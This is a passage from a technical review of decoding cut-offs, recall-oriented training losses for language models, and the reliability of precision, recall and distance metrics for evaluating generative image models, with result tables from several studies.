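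To find the valid tokens, they appended each candidate to the text, let the model continue with its most likely tokens, and had another language model judge the result. This test may accept too many tokens, since a capable model can often recover from a strange one. When they moved the cut-off down the ranking for one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, precision dropped sharply almost at once, while recall was still growing slowly tens of thousands of tokens down the list. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed all along the ranking, so no cut-off could separate them.

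Larger models did only slightly better. Across nine sizes and training stages of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, recall at a precision of 0.8 stayed low and did not rise consistently with size. The trade-off between precision and recall also worsened from the first position to the third.

A theorem in the same paper shows how these losses accumulate. If at m positions a precise cut-off has to discard a fixed share of the valid continuations, then any cut-off rule that keeps whole texts valid with probability 1 − δ has a recall of at most

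$$(1-\delta)^{-C}\, e^{-cm},$$

for some positive constants c and C. For example, losing 10% of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions leaves 12% of the valid texts. The result covers any rule that keeps a top part of the ranking, including rules that choose a different cut-off at each position.

It is harder to say how much variety the cut-offs remove in practice. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the usual cut-offs with a filter that, for the first two tokens of each text, kept only tokens they had labelled valid. Among settings with a validity of at least 0.8, the filter reached an embedding-based diversity of 0.40, against 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The standard deviations were between 0.12 and 0.15, so the ranges overlap a lot.

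The other problem is the shape of the distribution. GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when the researchers asked it for a random city, though it surely ranks many other cities above nonsense. To study this, they used tasks with a known set of valid answers, such as writing random digits or naming a US state. They define diversity as

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{e^{H}}{\text{number of valid texts}},$$

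where H is the entropy of the model's output among valid texts only. In the token example, diversity rises from 0.61 at t = 1 to 0.81 at t = 2, even though precision falls to 0.27, because the calculation leaves out the invalid tokens. It therefore has to be read together with precision.

Adjusting temperature alone provably cannot give a sharp distribution both high validity and high diversity, even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. If probabilities fall off geometrically down the ranking, nearly perfect validity requires a temperature so low that the top token gets almost all the probability. With at least two valid choices at each of m positions, diversity is then at most about 2^(−m), or 0.1% for ten positions. In measurements on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the trade-off for random digits got worse when the sequence grew from two digits to four, which agrees in direction with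 this bound.

One test separated errors in how the model ranked tokens from errors in where the cut-off fell. At each step, the researchers kept the k highest-ranked tokens, where k was the number of valid tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named US states, this rule reached a validity and diversity of 1, so the valid tokens ranked first and the ordinary rules had failed only because they cut in the wrong place. The same rule fell short for random digits, so the ranking was also at fault there.

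Other decoding rules try to limit the harm from high temperature. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematics to a few positions where a wrong token spoils the answer. Its method trains a small classifier to predict the risk at each position. The model picks its most likely token where the risk is high and samples at a high temperature elsewhere, which improved the balance between quality and diversity. *p-less Sampling* (2025) instead proposes a cut-off with no setting to tune. On science questions with Llama 2 7B, it gave higher accuracy than other rules at the same diversity. At high temperatures, the other rules' diversity rose sharply but their accuracy fell.

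### Training for recall

If higher temperatures bring little recall, a model needs to have the recall before anyone changes the temperature. Verine and colleagues therefore changed the training. The standard loss, negative log-likelihood (NLL), counts every token in the training texts equally. The alternatives multiply each token's term by a weight w:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \,\log Q(x_l \mid x_{<l})\right].$$

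Three earlier methods favour precision by giving less weight to tokens or texts that the model finds unlikely. *Trunc* drops the least likely training texts, *GOLD* uses the weight w = √Q, where Q is the model's probability for the token, and *TaiLr* uses a weight that shrinks when Q is very small. Each has a counterpart aimed at recall. *TruncR* drops the most likely texts. *c-Div* uses w = Q^(1−a) with a above 1, so at a = 1.4 a token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 6.3 and one with probability 0.9 gets 1.04. *λ-PR* targets a chosen point on the precision-recall curve and ignores tokens that already have enough probability.

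Setting the gradient of *c-Div* to zero shows that perfect training would make Q(x) proportional to P(x)^(1/a), which is the reference distribution at temperature a. P gives unacceptable tokens no probability, so flattening it cannot make them more likely, whereas flattening a trained model does, as the token example showed. Real training never reaches this optimum, so experiments are needed to measure the actual benefit over flattening a trained model.

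These are the results for Olmo-1B on WritingPrompts at t = 1, with precision and recall in percent.

| Loss | Precision | Recall | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| *GOLD* | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| *Trunc* | 85.5 | 8.9 | 0.074 |
| *TruncR* | 85.5 | 9.3 | 0.073 |
| *TaiLr* | 83.9 | 9.3 | 0.087 |
| *c-Div*, a = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| *λ-PR* | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

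*λ-PR* raised recall by 3.7 points and barely lowered precision. *c-Div* raised recall by 3 points but lowered precision by 27. *Trunc* and *TruncR*, which should have opposite effects, gave nearly identical scores. NLL still had the best MAUVE. *λ-PR* lowered precision more on other models. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model, it raised recall from 4.4 to 26.9 but lowered precision from 83.3 to 57.1.

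On MathQA-Python, the recall proxy rose with all the recall-oriented losses. Adding pass@1 gives a less favourable picture.

| Model and loss | pass@1 | pass@100 − pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B, NLL | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
| Olmo-1B, *TruncR* | 29.8 | 43.3 | 73.1 |
| Olmo-1B, *c-Div* | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| Olmo-1B, *λ-PR* | 6.4 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama, NLL | 8.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
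| Llama, *c-Div* | 8.2 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama, *λ-PR* | 8.3 | 42.1 | 50.4 |

Olmo-1B solved fewer problems in a hundred attempts when trained with any of the new losses than when trained with NLL. The instruction-tuned Llama model improved by three to four points with the new losses.

The better argument for these losses is that they improve the precision and recall a model can reach by adjusting temperature. On integer multiplication, models trained with a larger a had better precision and recall at every temperature tested from t = 0.1 to 5. On WritingPrompts, the new losses reached clearly higher recall than NLL at the same precision after temperature adjustment. However, training was less stable than with NLL.

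Klypa and Cherednichenko tested *λ-PR* independently, using the published settings. It produced the most varied text of any method they tested, but the writing was much worse. On short stories with Mistral-12B, Self-BLEU was 3.7, compared with 22.5 for NLL. Quality was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for NLL and 3.9 for the model before fine-tuning. Accuracy on factual questions also fell, and they left the method out of most later tests.

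The formula may explain this. With the settings Verine and colleagues used for stories (λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.00001, a second parameter of the loss), training on a 300-token text leaves out every token that already has a probability above about 0.0013, so nearly all the training goes into very unlikely tokens. Their runs started from a model that had already had a full round of ordinary training, and they used a very low learning rate. Both may have limited the damage.

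The GEM loss is a gentler approach. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it amounts to ordinary training applied to the model's output at a temperature below 1. If the sharpened output fits the data, the output at t = 1 is flatter than the data. Their method, TOFU, combines GEM with extra weight on tokens that the model underpredicts. On the Mistral stories, TOFU lowered Self-BLEU to 12.7 with a quality of 4.6.

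In the mathematics experiments, coverage is the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts, and precision is the average success rate of single attempts. Both are measured directly, without the subtraction that distorts the proxy. With Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, TOFU raised coverage from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. On the harder Minerva problems, the extra variety led to correct answers that standard training had missed, raising coverage from 30.9% to 38.6%, and the success rate barely changed.

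The same trade-off appears in training for reasoning. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) compared methods by pass@1 and pass@256. Several reinforcement-learning methods reached a high pass@1 but lost coverage. The paper's own method has a setting that controls the balance between the two. At one end of the setting, the model had the highest coverage and still improved pass@1 over the fine-tuned starting model. At the other end, it matched reinforcement learning on pass@1 and usually kept more coverage. No model was best at every number of attempts, so the right choice depends on how many answers the user can check.

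## Tests on cases where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true precision and recall of a real generator. To test a metric, researchers therefore build both the reference set and the generated set themselves, work out the correct scores, and check how close the metric comes to them.

Two overlapping cubes make the clearest test because the right answer is the same under every definition. Let P be uniform over a cube with sides of length 1, and let Q be uniform over the same cube shifted slightly along every axis, so that a fifth of its volume still overlaps the original. Both densities are 1 in the overlap, so support precision, support recall and the shared mass are all 0.2.

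Most tests are less clear-cut. When two Gaussians move apart, testers nearly always count a falling score as correct, although support-based precision and recall stay at 1. With real photographs, often only the direction in which a score should change is certain. For example, degrading the images should not raise precision.

### Fifteen simple checks

Räisä and colleagues collected tests with known answers from earlier papers, added four of their own, and ran them on six pairs of scores. All the data are artificial, with 1,000 points in each set unless the test varies the size.

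| What the researchers built | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Two Gaussians moving apart (also with an outlier, and with an extra heavy-tailed variable that both sets share) | both scores peak where the means coincide |
| Two Gaussians with one centre, the generated one going from narrow to wide | precision falls; recall rises, then stays high or falls |
| Ten real modes, nine of which vanish from the generated set, one by one or all together | precision stays high, recall falls |
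| Five real modes, and between one and ten generated ones | recall rises up to five modes, precision falls after five |
| Two real modes under one wide generated mode | precision falls as the real modes separate |
| The overlapping cubes, with both sets growing or only the generated one | both scores settle near 0.2 |
| Two sphere surfaces with one centre and different radii | both near 0 unless the radii match |
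| A ball inside a ring that it does not touch | both near 0 |
| Two Gaussians far apart in one variable and identical in up to 1,000 others | both near 0 |
| Two Gaussians far apart in one variable, with the other variable rescaled | both near 0 at every scale |
| A Gaussian and a copy rounded to whole numbers | precision near 0 if the real set is the rounded one, recall near 0 if the generated set is |

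A program checked the average of ten runs against fixed pass criteria. For example, a curve counted as peaked if its middle was at least 0.2 above both ends. A score that should be 0 or 1 had to come within 0.05 of that value. Many checks ran in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and the metric had to pass in all three.

Each score received 30 pass-or-fail results. Of these, 14 concern its general behaviour, 13 its exact values, and 3 its stability when the sample size or units change. Each cell below gives the number of passes for the precision-type score, then for the recall-type score. The last row comes from Salvy and colleagues, who later ran the same code on their own metrics.

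| Pair of scores | Behaviour (of 14) | Values (of 13) | All (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour precision and recall | 8 / 5 | 2 / 4 | 11 / 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 8 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 18 / 13 |
| Integrated alpha-precision and beta-recall | 6 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 11 / 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4 / 4 | 5 / 8 | 10 / 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 10 / 9 |
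| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 13 / 10 |
| Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage | 9 / 7 | 8 / 6 | 19 / 14 |

Every score fails at least a third of the tests. All of them fail when a cube is compared with a shifted copy of itself, although every definition of precision and recall gives the same answer there. In 64 dimensions, shifting a unit cube by only 0.025 along each axis reduces the overlap to a fifth. The total shift is 0.2, while two random points inside the cube are typically about 3.3 apart, so methods that judge closeness by the distances between sampled points can hardly detect it.

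Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current metrics of this kind are flawed, and that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. In 64 dimensions, for example, the best attainable integrated alpha-precision is about 0.5, a value that indicates poor data in fewer dimensions. Their recommendations depend on the purpose. For detecting dropped or invented modes, they prefer nearest-neighbour precision and probabilistic precision and recall. Where outliers matter, they advise against nearest-neighbour precision and recall and symmetric precision.

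### Objections to the checks

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that toy distributions lack the complexity of real data. They reply that simple cases isolate one fault at a time and have known answers, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder data. This is a good argument against trusting the scores' absolute values, but a weaker one against using them to compare models, because an error that affects every model in the same way doesn't change their order.

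Another objection is that some of the checks are irrelevant or wrong. The rounding check can fairly be criticized, because it requires the metric to treat the rounded and original sets as disjoint even at the finest setting, where the numbers differ by at most 0.0005 standard deviations. The researchers reply that one would have to discard many checks to rescue any metric, and the table supports them. All six precision-type scores in the original study share seven failing verdicts. Without those, Density still fails five of the remaining 23, and every other precision-type score fails at least ten.

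The last objection is that a metric can be useful without being perfect. The researchers agree, and ask only that users know which faults could affect their data.

Salvy and colleagues raised more specific complaints when they ran the benchmark. Clipped Coverage failed two checks because it scored 0.947 and 0.941 on identical distributions, just under the limit of 0.95. It also failed the check with five real modes because its score fell when the model generated modes absent from the real data. When the model generates the five real modes and five new ones equally often, each real mode holds 20% of P and 10% of Q, so the shared mass is 0.5. Clipped Coverage estimates the shared mass and should fall, but the pass criterion is based on support recall, which stays at 1. Seven of the published verdicts also changed in the rerun because the code draws different random numbers in each session,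 so a difference of one or two passes between metrics means little.

### Two pentagons

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues published tests meant to show that scores based on balls go wrong even in two dimensions. In one test, the reference set is the five corners of a pentagon with radius 1, and the other set is the centre and five corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned so that each corner points between two reference corners. The Fréchet distance between the sets is 0, and precision and recall are both 1.00 at k = 1. Coverage and both symmetric scores are also 1.00, and Density is 2.50.

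Neighbouring reference corners are 1.18 apart, so each reference ball has a radius of 1.18. Every corner of the larger pentagon is 0.66 from the two nearest reference corners, so it lies in both of their balls. The centre lies in all five. Newer scores do no better, since the same calculation gives 1 for both Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage.

The interpretation of this example depends on whether the points are samples or the whole distributions. If they are samples, 1.00 is a reasonable score, because every point of the second set is closer to the reference set than the reference points are to each other, and five points are too few to show that the distributions differ. If they are the whole distributions, the true scores are 0, and more sampling would reveal this. Among a thousand draws from the five corners, every draw has exact copies, so the balls shrink to radius 0 and precision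 and recall become 0. The example therefore shows how coarse the balls are in a small sample, but not that the method would still fail with more data.

### Damaged photographs

Vashist and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, compressed each one with Stable Diffusion's encoder, added random noise to the compressed version and decoded it. They used the clean photographs as the reference set and the damaged ones as the "generated" set, with DINOv2 features and k = 3. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at all six noise levels, although the damage was visible. Density fell from 1.21 to 1.18 and Coverage from 1.00 to 0.99. On ImageNet photographs with Inception features, precision fell only to 0.96.

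The test is unusually easy to pass because the reference set contains the clean original of every damaged image. Generated images in an ordinary evaluation have no such originals. With Inception features and k = 3, undamaged ImageNet photographs outside the reference set got a precision of 0.76, lower than the damaged copies. The experiment shows that a model could produce damaged copies of its training images and still get perfect precision. It is less informative about models that make new images. For such models, the contrast test of Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed is more relevant, since it compared different photographs and still found higher precision for washed-out ones.

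### BigGAN against newer generators

Vashist and colleagues also scored 32 versions of recent ImageNet generators, using 100,000 real and 100,000 generated images for each. BigGAN, from 2018, had a precision of 0.12. Drifting-L, a one-step generator from 2026, had 0.13, although it was far better on every other score in the comparison, including FID (1.24 against 6.67). In the supplementary results, the order of the two models depends on the settings.

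| DINOv2 features | k | BigGAN | Drifting-L | DiT-XL/2, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scaled to length 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| scaled to length 1 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| not scaled | 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| not scaled | 3 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Without scaling, BigGAN's precision is clearly higher than Drifting-L's. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, is ahead of both in every row.

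Recall also produced odd rankings. IMM, another fast generator, had a recall of 0.38 with a single step, compared with 0.35 for DiT-XL/2. IMM's recall peaked at two steps and then declined slightly, while its images kept improving. The large balls around scattered images probably explain the high recall.

Strictly speaking, the right answer is not known here, because the study did not ask people to rate the images. The evidence against precision is its disagreement with other metrics, one of which the researchers were proposing.

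### Distances instead of balls

The distances that Vashist and colleagues propose in place of the balls are a version of the Chamfer distance, which researchers use to compare 3D shapes. With K nearest neighbours instead of one, the formula for fidelity is

$$\text{fidelity distance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_K(y_j)}\lVert y_j - x\rVert,$$

where NN_K(y) is the set of the K real images closest to the generated image y. Swapping the real and generated sets gives the coverage distance. Lower is better for both.

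For the pentagons with K = 1, the fidelity distance is 0.72 and the coverage distance is 0.66. Vashist and colleagues take these nonzero values as correctly showing that the sets differ. But two samples from the same distribution also have nonzero distances, so a nonzero value alone does not show that the sets come from different distributions.

The damaged photographs give stronger support. As the noise increased, the fidelity distance on the LAION images rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. The coverage distance rose by the same amount even though no photograph was removed, so the coverage distance does not separate lost variety from lost quality. The twins affect this metric too. On ImageNet, the most heavily damaged copies had a fidelity distance of 10.57, lower than the 11.21 for fresh photographs, even though the fresh photographs had a larger reference set, which tends to shorten the distances.

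For one generator, the fidelity distance was less sensitive to k than precision was. Raising k from 1 to 10 took precision from 0.52 to 0.95, while the distance only rose from 10.50 to 12.32. Computing the distances for 100,000 images per set takes 4 seconds, compared with 52 for precision and recall. Each image also has its own distance, which makes it possible to find the worst generated images and the real images that no generated image resembles.

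These distances have no scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two sets of real photographs is 315, 10.65 or 0.62, depending on the formula, and 40.5 with a small version of DINOv2. A reader cannot tell from a value of 10.5 whether a model is good. One generator scored 10.50 when real photographs scored 10.59. Only a model that copies the reference images can reach 0, so the best possible score would be a sign of memorization. Dividing by the distance for held-out real images would give a perfect model a score of 1, but a model that has learned nothing would still have no fixed score.

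In one test with missing classes, the reference set had 10,000 photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the "generated" set had 50,000 real photographs from progressively fewer of those classes. If the classes do not overlap, the true recall is the share of classes that remain, so estimates can be compared with a known value.

| Classes in the "generated" set | True recall | Nearest-neighbour recall | Coverage distance |
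|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 10.09 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 11.23 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 12.11 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 12.99 |

Both metrics move in the right direction. The estimated recall of 0.36 is much too high when nine-tenths of the classes are missing, but it is low enough that a reader would suspect a serious gap in coverage. A reader who saw a coverage distance of 12.99 would have no reason to suspect one without also seeing the value for the full set.

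### Errors measured against a straight line

Salvy and colleagues tested whether their scores fall in proportion to the share of bad samples. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves, used one as the reference and replaced a growing share x of the other with images of pure noise. The score should then be 1 − x.

Most precision-type scores passed, because each is an average over generated samples and every noise image contributes 0. Of the recall-type scores, only Clipped Coverage decreased linearly with the share of noise images. When 80% of the images are noise, the formula for Coverage at k = 5 gives about 0.60, but the shared mass is 0.2 and the support recall is 1. On ImageNet, with 50,000 images per set and ten repetitions, both clipped scores again decreased linearly, with a standard deviation below 0.01.

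*CADMA* tabulates the average absolute difference between each score and the expected straight line. The researchers moved generated samples out of most modes into a single remaining one, or replaced them with outliers, using Gaussian mixtures and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Recall-type score | Gaussian, samples moved | Gaussian, outliers | CIFAR-10, samples moved | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average error |
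|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-recall | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.368 | 0.560 | 0.355 |
| Nearest-neighbour recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| TopR | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.240 | 0.135 |
| Recall cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
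| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| C_cap (one-to-one matching) | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

The two scores at the bottom are far more accurate than the rest, but the expected lines follow the shared mass, which only those two scores estimate. C_cap would be off by about 0.43 halfway through the Gaussian test with moved samples if it were measured against support recall.

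Nearest-neighbour recall also gives even a perfect model too low a score, which accounts for part of its error. Comparing a model's score with that of real data would reduce this part of the error. The researchers ran the other scores at their recommended settings but checked a range of k for C_cap on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Who chose the tests

The researchers who propose a metric usually choose its tests. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed introduced both the sphere test and the symmetric scores, which are the only scores in the benchmark that pass every part of that test but which do badly when modes disappear. In the noise test of Salvy and colleagues, the correct result is a straight line, which their calibration was built to produce.

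The pentagon, damage and ranking tests all come from the paper that proposes Chamfer distances, and they leave out the clipped scores. Vashist and Li, who both worked on that paper, had published ROMS-IMLE a few months earlier. They train that generator to minimize the coverage distance with K = 1, but in a different feature space. Models trained this way have an obvious advantage on the distance, though this does not make it a bad metric.

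Tests by outsiders are more convincing. The *CADMA* table is such a test for Clipped Coverage, which came second even though the researchers had an interest in a poor result for their closest rival. The 15 checks are partly an outside test, because Salvy and colleagues ran their own metrics on a benchmark designed by others. Räisä and colleagues also had little reason to favour their own work. Two of the three had helped to create alpha-precision and beta-recall, which passed only 11 and 9 of the 30 verdicts respectively.

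Salvy and colleagues also checked their scores, Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, against human error rates collected by Stein and colleagues. The correlations were above 0.8 on three of the four datasets, but there was no significant correlation on the fourth, FFHQ faces. Clipped Coverage correlated about as well as Clipped Density, probably because better generators tend to be better at both fidelity and coverage, so the agreement is weak evidence for Clipped Coverage in particular.

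### The case for continued use

Few image papers have stopped using precision and recall. ROMS-IMLE reports both scores, which the same researchers criticized shortly afterwards. On about 1,000 photographs of flowers, a new loss function improved the model's FID from 31.2 to 13.9. Precision rose from 0.79 to 0.93, while recall only went from 0.72 to 0.73, and neither score varied by more than 0.02 between training runs. The improvement was therefore almost entirely in image quality, which FID alone could not have shown.

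Large differences in precision also remain informative despite the criticisms. In the comparison of 32 ImageNet generators, the nine with a precision of at least 0.25 were also the nine with the lowest fidelity distances. The failures of precision were in comparisons between models with similar scores, such as BigGAN and Drifting-L.

The same defence works less well for recall. IMM with two, four and eight steps has the three highest recall values in that comparison, but its coverage distances are worse than those of a dozen other models. A large gap in recall can still be informative, as between BigGAN (0.06) and DiT-XL/2 (0.35), but a high recall is suspect when precision is low.

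Scaling the feature vectors changed BigGAN's precision by 0.11 at k = 1, but changed DiT-XL/2's by only 0.01. A gap of 0.05 between two versions of one model, measured the same way, can therefore be meaningful, but the same gap between a GAN and a diffusion model may come from the choice of measurement settings.
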